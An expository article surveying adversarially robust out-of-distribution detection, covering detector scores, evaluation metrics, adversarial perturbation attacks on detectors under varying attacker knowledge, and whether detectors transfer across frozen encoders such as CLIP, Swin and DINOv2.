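# Adversarially robust out-of-distribution detection: can a detector be plug-and-play across encoders?

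## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and what would make it plug-and-play?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that resemble those data are in-distribution (ID). Detectors are needed because an ordinary classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten labels to any image, often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it predicted a digit with 91% confidence. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel also showed how to test whether a detector can separate ID from OOD inputs by taking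 each kind from a different existing dataset.

How hard it is to detect OOD inputs depends on which ID and OOD data are paired. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses the usual division into near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Near-OOD inputs differ from the ID data mainly in what they depict. For example, if the ID data are CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), then CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred other classes) is near-OOD. Far-OOD inputs, such as the street-view house numbers in the SVHN dataset, also look different. When the reference data are only "normal" examples, usually without class labels, the same task is called novelty or anomaly detection.

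### From input to decision

A pretrained network called an encoder, or backbone, first turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $z=\phi(x)$, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. If the network is a classifier, one more layer turns $z$ into logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, one raw number per class. The detector head uses the features or the logits to compute an OOD score $S(x)$. Here a higher score always means the input is more likely OOD. The detector flags the input if $S(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and accepts it otherwise. Developers usually choose $\tau$ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, which requires no OOD examples.

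Most current detectors are post-hoc, meaning they are added to an already trained network and leave its weights, including the encoder's, frozen. Four scores recur throughout this literature.

The maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, converts the logits into probabilities and takes low confidence as a sign of an OOD input:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_k p_k(x),\qquad p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

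The energy score uses the same logits but skips the conversion:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=-T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant, often 1. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that softmax confidence discards useful information because it depends only on the gaps between logits, not on their overall size. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, which are almost useless for telling them apart, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

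The Mahalanobis score leaves the logits aside and measures how far the features lie from the nearest class:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses labelled training data to estimate $\mu_c$, the mean feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$, the covariance of the features around their class means. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where ID features vary little. A label-free version uses one mean and one covariance for all the reference data. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) applies this version to frozen vision and language encoders.

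The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score makes no assumption about the shape of the feature cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the feature vectors of the training set, each scaled to length 1, and measure the distance from the new input to the $k$-th closest of them:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert \bar z-\bar z_{(k)}\rVert_2,\qquad \bar z=z/\lVert z\rVert_2$$

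Lee et al. and Sun et al. give their scores the opposite sign, so a higher score means in-distribution. The ranking of inputs is the same either way.

| Score | Takes from the network | Needs from reference data, besides a threshold | Labels for fitting the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | logits | nothing | no |
| Energy | logits | nothing | no |
| Mahalanobis | features | class means and a shared covariance | yes, except in the label-free version |
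| k-NN | features | a stored feature vector for each reference input | no |

These requirements limit which encoders a detector can work with. An encoder such as DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, has no class outputs, so the two logit scores can't be computed until someone trains a classifier on top. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues also has a fuller version that combines several layers and shifts the input slightly along a gradient before scoring it. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the plain score caught 54.5% of the OOD images at the usual 95% threshold, and the full version caught 96.4%. Encoders that return just a final vector, as commercial embedding services do, support only the plain score.

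### Measuring detection

The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input. For example, if three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and three OOD inputs score 3.5, 5.5 and 6.5, only one of the nine pairs is in the wrong order (3.5 against 4), so the AUROC is 8/9. An attacker could change these scores by altering the inputs.

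| Situation | ID scores | OOD scores | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1, 2, 4 | 3.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| OOD scores fall by 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| OOD scores fall by 2, ID scores rise by 2 | 3, 4, 6 | 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| OOD scores fall by 3, ID scores rise by 3 | 4, 5, 7 | 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 0 of 9 | 0% |

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, so a value below 50% means that the detector tends to score OOD inputs as more normal than ID ones. The defender cannot fix this by flipping the sign of the score, because that would misrank unattacked inputs, and an attacker who knew of the flip would push the other way. An AUROC under attack is also hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the attacker altered. In the table, the same shift of 2 lowers the AUROC by 22 points when it is applied only to the OOD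 inputs and by 56 points when it is applied to both OOD and ID inputs.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and is the share of OOD inputs that also pass as ID. In the toy example, a threshold of 4 accepts all three ID inputs and one of the three OOD inputs. After the OOD scores fall by 2, it accepts two of the OOD inputs. On real data, detectors with similar AUROC can have very different FPR95. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compares detectors on ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier. A detector that uses the largest raw logit has a far-OOD AUROC of 83.5%, slightly better than the 82.6% of DICE, a method that removes some of the network's weights before scoring. But at the 95% threshold, the largest-logit detector accepts 79% of the OOD images,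 while DICE accepts 51%.

### How an attacker moves the score

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to the input, computed to alter the network's output. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits its size, usually per pixel, so that $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$. A common choice for images is $\varepsilon=8/255$, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. A person would still recognise the result as the same picture.

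The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it against classifiers, where the attacker wants to raise the classification loss $L$:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x_t)\big)$$

In each round, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then brings any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back within that limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it ended at very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.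 But their evidence is for classification loss, and it may not extend to a detector whose score involves random noise or a search through stored neighbours, because the gradient may be less reliable there.

To attack a detector, one puts the OOD score in place of the loss. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, do this with a sign $d$ that depends on the true nature of the input:

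$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,d\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x S(x_t)\big),\qquad d=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } x \text{ is ID}\\ -1 & \text{if } x \text{ is OOD}\end{cases}$$

With $d=+1$, the score of a normal input rises above the threshold and the detector gives a false alarm. In a medical system, that might send a routine scan to a human reader, and enough false alarms would make the detector useless. With $d=-1$, the score of a foreign input falls below the threshold and the detector misses it, so the classifier's meaningless answer goes through unchecked. A defence may work in only one direction, so Stoica and colleagues test both.

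An attack can target the detector or the classifier underneath it. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* that the literature has used "robustness" for both cases. An image altered to change the classifier's label may not change the OOD score, so good detection on such images is weak evidence that the detector can withstand an attack on the score itself. From here on, robust AUROC means AUROC on inputs altered to change the OOD score, and it can be interpreted only alongside the attack and budget used.

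### Three meanings of plug-and-play

Lorenz and colleagues say that post-hoc detectors in general have a "plug-and-play nature" and need no access to the original training data. The two logit scores need only some ID examples to set a threshold, but k-NN and Mahalanobis, which are among the sixteen detectors they study, do need the training data. "Plug-and-play" can mean at least three different things.

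In the weakest sense of plug-and-play, the detector can be refitted on another encoder. Sun and colleagues call their k-NN detector "model-agnostic" in this sense, because the same procedure runs on convolutional networks and transformers. The stored features do not carry over, so someone has to pass the whole reference set through each new encoder and store the results. The settings may change too. Sun and colleagues chose $k$ from ten candidates by validation, getting 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

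A stronger promise is that a detector can be refitted to a new encoder with the same settings, so nobody has to tune it. Shin and Kim's method, PLUS, adds a correction to an existing detector's score. For each class, it finds the 16 most active units in a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites features as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary) and measures how unusual an input looks along those units' directions. It then adds half of that measurement to the standardised original score. The number 16 and the weight of one half stay fixed across seven encoders, and near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors with those encoders. PLUS still needs a new autoencoder, class statistics and standardisation for each encoder. Barkley and colleagues do something similar with a small diffusion model trained on the features. They chose one noise level on a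 single validation task and kept it for every encoder, but the diffusion model needs about two minutes of training each time.

Taken literally, plug-and-play would mean moving a fitted detector to a new encoder unchanged. This normally fails for k-NN and Mahalanobis detectors, often because the two encoders produce feature vectors of different lengths. The ResNet-18 that Sun and colleagues used produces 512 features, DINOv2-base produces 768, and the language model Qwen3-4B produces 2,560. Mahalanobis fails because a 512-by-512 covariance matrix cannot multiply a vector of 768 numbers, and k-NN fails because the distance it uses is undefined between vectors of different lengths.

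A detector fitted on one encoder may not work on another, even if both have the same feature width. Training does not fix what a given feature stands for, so *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) warns that independently trained networks need not express related features in the same coordinates. For example, an encoder A with two features might place ID inputs around (10, 0) and a certain OOD input at (0, −10). Encoder B is identical except that its feature plane is rotated by 90 degrees, which puts the ID inputs around (0, 10) and the OOD input at (10, 0). B is as good an encoder as A, but a Mahalanobis head fitted on A, with mean (10, 0) and for simplicity $\Sigma=I$, gives a typical ID input on B a score of $10^2+10^2=200$ and the OOD input a score of 0. The ranking of the two inputs is reversed even without an attack.

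Refitting repairs this particular damage exactly. If B's features are $Rz$ for some rotation $R$, the new mean is $R\mu$, the new covariance is $R\Sigma R^\top$, and

$$(Rz-R\mu)^\top(R\Sigma R^\top)^{-1}(Rz-R\mu)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

so every input gets its old score back. Distances between neighbours also survive a rotation, provided that the stored features come from B as well. This is why refitting is cheap and natural, and why it is what most papers mean by plug-and-play. Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, though. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) finds that the angles between feature vectors often survive a change of training conditions, but often is not always, and no refitting can bring back a distinction that the new encoder fails to make.

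The nearest thing to a detector moved unchanged between encoders comes from work on text. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) trained a linear classifier on one company's text embeddings and froze it. They then fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) from a second company's embeddings into the first space, and computed energy scores from the frozen classifier's logits. With a Google Gemini classifier for news topics and OpenAI embeddings, AUROC went from 0.908 on the native embeddings to 0.891 on the mapped ones. With an OpenAI classifier for question types and Cohere embeddings, it fell from 0.954 to 0.802, while on the same task with Qwen embeddings it rose from 0.738 to 0.916. The results are encouraging on average but hard to predict for any one pair. The classifier head stays fixed, but the map is new and fitting it requires passing the same texts through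 both encoders, so it seems fairer to call this a fixed head with a fitted adapter. All of these figures are for unattacked text.

### Attaching, detecting and resisting

A detector can attach to an encoder if their interfaces match. One successful run is enough to show that they do, and checking whether the encoder supplies the logits, features or gradients that the detector's score requires is usually enough too.

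A detector can run on a new encoder without errors and still be useless, so its performance has to be measured on that encoder. Shin and Kim tested ASH, a detector that prunes and rescales the network's internal activations before scoring, with ImageNet as ID. Averaged over near- and far-OOD data, its AUROC is 88.7% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but 52.2% and 45.4% on the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, no better than guessing. The Mahalanobis score does better on the transformer ViT-B/16, with 87.2% compared to 66.6% on ResNet-50. Encoders can also share an architecture and differ only in how they were trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 such versions of ResNet-50.

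Resistance to attack needs evidence of its own, even where clean detection has carried over. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x S=J_\phi(x)^\top\,\nabla_z S$$

where $J_\phi$, the encoder's Jacobian, records how much each feature moves when each pixel moves. Refitting changes $\nabla_z S$ and leaves $J_\phi$ as it was. Two encoders can therefore support equally good detectors on clean images while one of them lets a change of 8/255 throw the features much further than the other does. The detector of Mirzaei and Mathis sits on a robust encoder, one that they first trained on attacked images so that its features would move little. Its robust AUROC describes that pairing of head and encoder, and says little about the same head on an ordinary network. Even for a method designed for frozen encoders, the evidence can be narrower than the label. Stoica and colleagues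 present their detector as model-agnostic and test it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but their attacks cover only the two CIFAR datasets. To support a claim of robustness on a new encoder, someone has to run the attack again, through that encoder and in both directions.

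## How do small perturbations defeat these detectors, and what must the attacker know?

An attacker can change a classifier's label without changing the OOD score, or change the score without changing the label. Suppose a network with two classes gives an ID image the logits (5, 1). Its softmax confidence is 0.98, so $S_{\text{MSP}}$ is 0.02. An attacker can make the label wrong by changing the logits to (1, 5). $S_{\text{MSP}}$ stays at 0.02 and the energy score doesn't change either, because neither depends on which class has the larger logit. To cause a false alarm, the attacker can instead change the logits to (2.1, 1.9), which keeps the label right but raises $S_{\text{MSP}}$ to 0.45.

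A label attack also needs a correct label to move the prediction away from, and an OOD image has none. Tests that use label attacks therefore alter only ID images, so they can't show whether an attacker could make the detector accept an OOD image as ID.

### Sixteen detectors against attacks on the label

Lorenz and colleagues ran such a test on 16 post-hoc detectors. They altered ID test images to make the classifier mislabel them, then measured how well each detector separated the altered images from clean ones. They call success at this "unified robustness", as opposed to "robust OOD detection".

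The evaluation used four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single gradient step, while PGD takes many. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary. Masked PGD can change the pixels in one patch of the image by any amount. The perturbation limit for FGSM and PGD was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, which PGD fooled on 99.97% of images.

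| Detector | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.5% | 60.8% | 22.2% | 4.1% |
| Energy | 74.4% | 63.8% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| k-NN | 68.4% | 58.1% | 48.4% | 55.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 52.9% | 49.2% | 90.0% | 99.95% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 73.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 95.2% |

An AUROC of 0.1% means that the energy detector scored nearly every altered image as more normal than the clean images. This is probably because PGD keeps raising the classification loss after the label has flipped. The wrong class ends up with a very large logit, which makes the energy score indicate an ID input. DeepFool stops near the decision boundary, where the classifier is less confident, so the logit-based detectors catch a few more of its images.

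Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 detectors are inadequate and that only the two Mahalanobis detectors partly hold. "Partly" is the right word. The plain Mahalanobis detector is almost perfect against PGD and close to guessing against FGSM, which is the weaker attack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 its AUROC against PGD is 84.5%, and at the usual 95% threshold it still accepts 48% of the altered images. (Lorenz and colleagues also list results for a 200-class version of ImageNet and for the transformer Swin-T, but the two columns are identical, probably through a copying error.)

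A proposed roadmap for testing detectors has four levels. The first uses strong attacks on the classifier, the second adds larger models and datasets, the third requires a strategy against attackers who work around the defence, and the fourth uses attacks designed for the detector itself, including OOD images altered to pass as ID. Under this proposal, every new detector should face at least the first level, but the fourth is not the ultimate goal of OOD detection. That is reasonable for a detector that only has to handle naturally occurring OOD images, but the fourth level matters most if someone has a reason to get an image past the detector.

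A toy problem shows why success at the first level does not guarantee success at the last. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) placed two squares of ID points and two squares of outliers on a plane and let the attacker move any point by up to 1.5 units along each axis. They trained a small network to be confident on the ID points and unsure on the outliers, and included attacked ID points in the training. The network correctly classified every point the attacker could reach from the ID squares. But some points within reach of the outlier squares still passed as ID, even though a network that gets everything right exists for this layout.

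### Attacking the score itself

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked the OOD score of one of the best detectors of the time. The detector used a large vision transformer (ViT-L/16) pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, its Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 98%, compared with roughly 96% for people. Fort took the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels and adjusted the pixels along it in 30 small steps.

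In one example, a photograph of a crab, which is an ID image, went from a Mahalanobis score of about 1,000 to about 2,800, typical of an OOD image. A change too small to see can do this because it acts on every pixel at once. For a small budget, the most that the score can change is approximately

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\delta^\top\nabla_x S=\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x S\rVert_1$$

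which is the budget multiplied by the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. Fort's network takes images of 384 × 384 pixels in three colours, or 442,368 numbers. With a budget of 1/255, a shift of 1,800 needs an average gradient of only about 1. In other words, changing one colour value all the way from 0 to 255 would move the score by about 1, but nudging all of them by a single level, each in the right direction, moves it by 1,800.

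Fort tabulates AUROC at this one budget, 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255. CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset throughout.

| Score | OOD data | AUROC, no attack | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | below 10% |
| Mahalanobis | SVHN | 99.4% | 34.5% |
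| Relative Mahalanobis | SVHN | 97.2% | 43.2% |

The Mahalanobis score separated 99.95% of pairs correctly in the ImageNet test of Lorenz and colleagues, but here it does worse than guessing at a quarter of the perturbation budget. The encoders and datasets differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. It does show that a good result against label attacks is little evidence of robustness to attacks on the score.

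The zero-shot detector was the most fragile of all. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It needs no training images from CIFAR-100, only the names of the ID and OOD classes, and it compares an image's best match among the ID names with its best match among the OOD names.

The relative Mahalanobis score was the sturdiest. It subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all ID data, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

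$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x)=\min_c\big[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\big]-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

On CIFAR-10 it kept 30 points more AUROC than the plain score. On SVHN it kept 9 points more, and the AUROC of both scores ended below 50%. SVHN is far-OOD and easier to detect without an attack, but this did not protect the detectors under attack. Fort sees weak evidence that far-OOD tasks may even be more vulnerable.

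These figures probably overstate the detectors' robustness. Fort altered only the OOD images and used a simple attack with a fixed step size, so a more careful attacker should do at least as well. The samples were also small, with at most 128 altered images, so differences of a few points mean little.

An attacker who can only upload small images is much weaker than one who can alter the network's actual input, at least at a budget of 1/255. CIFAR images have 32 × 32 pixels, and the software enlarges them before they reach the network. Fort lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC to 41.3% by altering the enlarged image, but only to 93.1% by altering the original with the same budget. The original has 144 times fewer values to change, and enlarging it smooths out the changes.

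Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a larger budget, 8/255, to attack a ResNet-18 detector trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a classifier to be unsure about a set of sample outliers. The detector took images at their original 32 × 32 size. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, its AUROC fell from 90.6% without an attack to 0.2% when they altered the OOD images and to 0.4% when they altered the ID images.

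### Imitating the features of a normal image

An attacker can also target the encoder's features instead of the detector's score. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attacked CLIP ViT-G this way. This encoder has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-caption pairs. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they picked a random CIFAR-100 training image and altered the CIFAR-10 image until the two feature vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. In one example, they matched the features of a deer image to those of an apple image.

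They then tried two detectors on the altered images. The AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 87.6% to 50.3%, even though they had removed each target image from the detector's reference set. The AUROC of a detector based on similarity to the class names fell from 94.2% to 49.5%. So the encoder was vulnerable despite its size and huge training set.

The results cannot be compared directly with Fort's, because Adaloglou and colleagues limited the number of steps, not the size of the change. They describe the changes as invisible to people, but they also report visible traces along the edges of the square patches that the transformer divides an image into. A smoother version of the attack left fewer traces and was slightly less effective, with AUROCs of 55.8% and 51.9%.

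ViT-G's AUROC stayed higher than that of the CLIP detector, which Fort drove below 10%, probably because the two attacks have different end points rather than because ViT-G is more robust. If an OOD image has the features of an ID image, a score computed from those features cannot separate them, and the AUROC settles near 50%. Fort's attack lowers the score directly and can continue until the OOD images score as more normal than real ID images.

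### How much less knowledge costs the attacker

Fort's attacker has full access to the encoder's weights, the detector head and everything fitted to the reference data. A real attacker may know the encoder but not the head, or may only be able to submit images and see the outputs. An attacker who knows neither part can also perturb images to fool a different model and hope they work on the target.

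Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared three of these cases on their own detector, HALO, which they had trained to resist attacks. They used CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, and the full-access attack had a budget of 8/255.

| Attacker's access | AUROC, OOD images altered | AUROC, OOD and ID images altered |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Queries only, 1,000 rounds | 78.4% | 68.6% |
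| Images prepared on another robust detector | 78.3% | 69.2% |
| Full access | 67.9% | 45.5% |

The two attackers with limited access did about two fifths of the damage that an attacker with full access did. This result comes from one defended detector, and an undefended one might lose far more to the same attackers. The comparison also leaves out an attacker who knows the encoder but not the head, which is the most realistic case for detectors on public encoders.

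### When the attacker knows the encoder but not the head

The most detailed evidence on this case comes from a related task, detecting AI-generated images. *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors built similarly to OOD detectors, with a small trained head on top of a frozen public encoder. The encoders were CLIP, Swin and DINOv2, all vision transformers.

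Musso and colleagues assume that the attacker has the encoder's weights but knows nothing about the head. The attacker trains a substitute head and uses it to compute a perturbation within 8/255. In the main comparison, they trained the substitute on the same dataset of real and fake images as the detector, with the same augmentation. They compared this attack with one that has full access and with two simpler attacks. The success rate is the share of images that the detector classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

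| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to encoder and head | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Encoder known, full substitute head | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Encoder known, substitute head of one linear layer | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Encoder known, no substitute head | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

On CLIP and Swin, keeping the head secret gave the defender almost no protection. The attack in the bottom row, which pushes an image's features away from their starting point in any direction, works about half as well, so it helps the attacker to know roughly which direction matters to the head. The attacker can learn this from little data. Against the CLIP detector, an attack using a substitute head trained on just 100 real and 100 fake images from that dataset succeeded 98.5% of the time. The success rate also stayed above 98% whether the real head had one, two or three layers. It fell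 to 85% when the attacker trained on a different dataset, and to 70% when the attacker also did not know how the defender had augmented the training images.

DINOv2 behaved differently. Even with full access, the attack succeeded at a rate of only 0.62. Hiding the head from the attacker lowered the rate to 0.56, so most of the resistance must come from something else. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training on whole images and patches, together with extra input tokens that absorb artefacts, gives it a smoother feature space with fewer sharp gradients to exploit. This is a plausible guess, but the experiment does not isolate either cause. The attack ran for 14 steps, and a longer or better-tuned one might succeed more often.

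The 0.62 figure does not mean the detector is safe either. Under that attack, the AUC of the DINOv2 detector fell from 0.83 to 0.32, which is worse than chance. DINOv2 looks like the best of three vulnerable encoders.

It is unclear how far this carries over to OOD detection. A fake-image head separates two classes, and the attacker can collect examples of both. An OOD head depends on the ID data, which may be private, as with a hospital's scans, and that should make a substitute harder to train. But a post-hoc OOD head usually applies a published formula to those data, so the attacker has less to guess.

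The attack on CLIP ViT-G by Adaloglou and colleagues is more direct evidence, although they did not present it as a test of attacker knowledge. For each image, it used the encoder and a single ID example, but not the rest of the reference set, the class names or the formula of either detector. Both detectors failed. The attack did not limit the size of the change, so the result may not hold at 8/255. Still, it suggests that an attacker can use a handful of ID images instead of knowledge of the head.

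An attacker needs to know little beyond the encoder. The gradient of the score is $J_\phi(x)^\top\nabla_z S$, and anyone who downloads the encoder can compute the first factor exactly. They don't know which direction in feature space lowers the score, but one normal image gives a fair indication of it. The encoder also contains nearly all of the detector's parameters. A ViT-L/16 encoder has 303 million, while a Mahalanobis head for its 1,024 features and 100 classes adds about 627,000 fitted numbers, or 0.2% as many.

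A plug-and-play detector is easiest to attach when the encoder is a standard public model with unchanged weights, but this is also when the attacker starts with the most knowledge, including the encoder's exact gradients. A developer could withhold those gradients by fine-tuning the encoder privately, but would then lose the convenience of an off-the-shelf frozen encoder.

### When the attacker can only send queries

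An attacker without the encoder's weights can still learn from the system's outputs. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes attacks that see a score or a list of probabilities from attacks that see only the predicted label, and treats the first kind as generally stronger. An OOD detector can likewise return its OOD score or only "accepted" or "rejected". Returning the score lets an attacker see whether each small change helped, even before the image crosses the threshold.

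Queries take time and make an attack easier to notice. According to *Blacklight* (2020), even the most efficient attacks of that time sent thousands of queries to produce one adversarial image. Nearly all of these queries were slight variations on the same picture, so a service could notice the attack by comparing incoming images. An attacker working offline on a public encoder sends nothing until the image is finished.

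The attacker can make the search easier by giving up per-pixel noise. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tests three searches for natural variations of OOD images, each using only the detector's score. The first varies five numbers that control rotation, position, size and shear, and the second varies four that control colour. The third looks for the worst cases among new images from a generator trained on the OOD data. These changes are easy to see and exceed per-pixel budgets such as 8/255, but a picture of a house number still shows a house number, so it remains OOD.

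With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, at least seven of the tested detectors were close to perfect on unaltered images, but their scores diverged under the search. A Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 99.3% to 74.7% under geometric changes and to 48.4% under colour changes. ATOM, a detector trained on attacked outliers, kept 99.2% under small per-pixel perturbations of the OOD images but fell to 90.8% under geometric changes and to 61.6% on the generated images. A high robust AUROC therefore applies only to the kind of change tested, and an attacker can use another kind.

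### Do perturbations made on one encoder work on another?

An attacker who does not know which encoder a detector uses can guess one and prepare images on it. Musso and colleagues tested this by preparing images on each of their three encoders and trying them on detectors built on the other two. When images were transferred between CLIP and Swin, in either direction, the success rate was about 0.56 and the AUC after the attack was about 0.35. A wrong guess between these two encoders thus reduced the attacker's successes by nearly half but still left the detector worse than chance. Images prepared on CLIP or Swin rarely fooled the DINOv2 detector, with success rates of 0.08 to 0.10. Images prepared on DINOv2 succeeded more often, at rates of 0.31 on CLIP and 0.28 on Swin.

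It is unclear why CLIP and Swin share so much. Musso and colleagues point to similar pretraining objectives, but elsewhere they contrast CLIP's image-text matching with Swin's supervised training. With only three encoders, it is hard to tell whether the objective, the architecture or the training data determines how much encoders share.

Fort's experiments with ensembles suggest a similar partial overlap in weaknesses for OOD scores. He averaged the Mahalanobis scores of two transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and attacked the average with full access to both. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the individual detectors fell to AUROCs of 56.1% and 54.9%, and the ensemble fell to 68.7%. With relative Mahalanobis scores, the individual detectors fell to 69.8% and 68.5%, and the ensemble to 78.6%. Averaging would have helped much less if the same pixel changes were best against both networks,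 though one might expect it to help more if their weaknesses had nothing in common.

Other work on vision encoders gives mixed evidence on whether perturbations transfer between models. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports a "universal vulnerability" of CLIP, with consequences for pretrained encoders and the vision-language models built on them. *VEAttack* (2025) finds that perturbations transfer poorly between the large encoders inside different vision-language models, such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL. It proposes that this happens because the encoders' features form separate clusters, so a perturbation tuned to one feature space is irrelevant to another.

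Separate clusters are not enough to explain this. If two encoders' features differ only by a rotation, their clusters can lie far apart, but a Mahalanobis detector refitted to each encoder gives every image the same score on both. Any perturbation that works on the first therefore works equally well on the second. Transfer depends on whether the same pixel changes move an image towards the ID data in both encoders, which a map of the features does not show.

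Adaloglou and colleagues left the transfer of attacks between encoders to future work, so the fake-image results are the closest guide for OOD detectors on frozen encoders. They suggest that switching a detector from CLIP to DINOv2 would stop most images prepared to attack CLIP from working. If the attacker then identified and downloaded the new encoder, the success rate on DINOv2 could rise from about 0.1 to as much as 0.56.

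## Can an out-of-distribution detector catch adversarial examples aimed at a classifier?

A detector can also guard a classifier against an attacker who alters ID images until the classifier mislabels them. The detector is supposed to flag these images, whereas in direct attacks on the OOD score, flagging an altered ID image was a false alarm because the image still showed the same thing. To do both jobs perfectly, a detector would have to flag the altered ID images that fool the classifier and accept all other altered ID images.

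### Adversarial examples as outliers

Lee and colleagues proposed using one Mahalanobis score to detect both OOD inputs and adversarial examples. The idea is that a trained classifier gathers each class's features into a compact cloud, but an attacker can get a wrong label by pushing an image across the decision boundary without moving its features into the wrong class's cloud. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses this detector as a baseline and gives the same reason.

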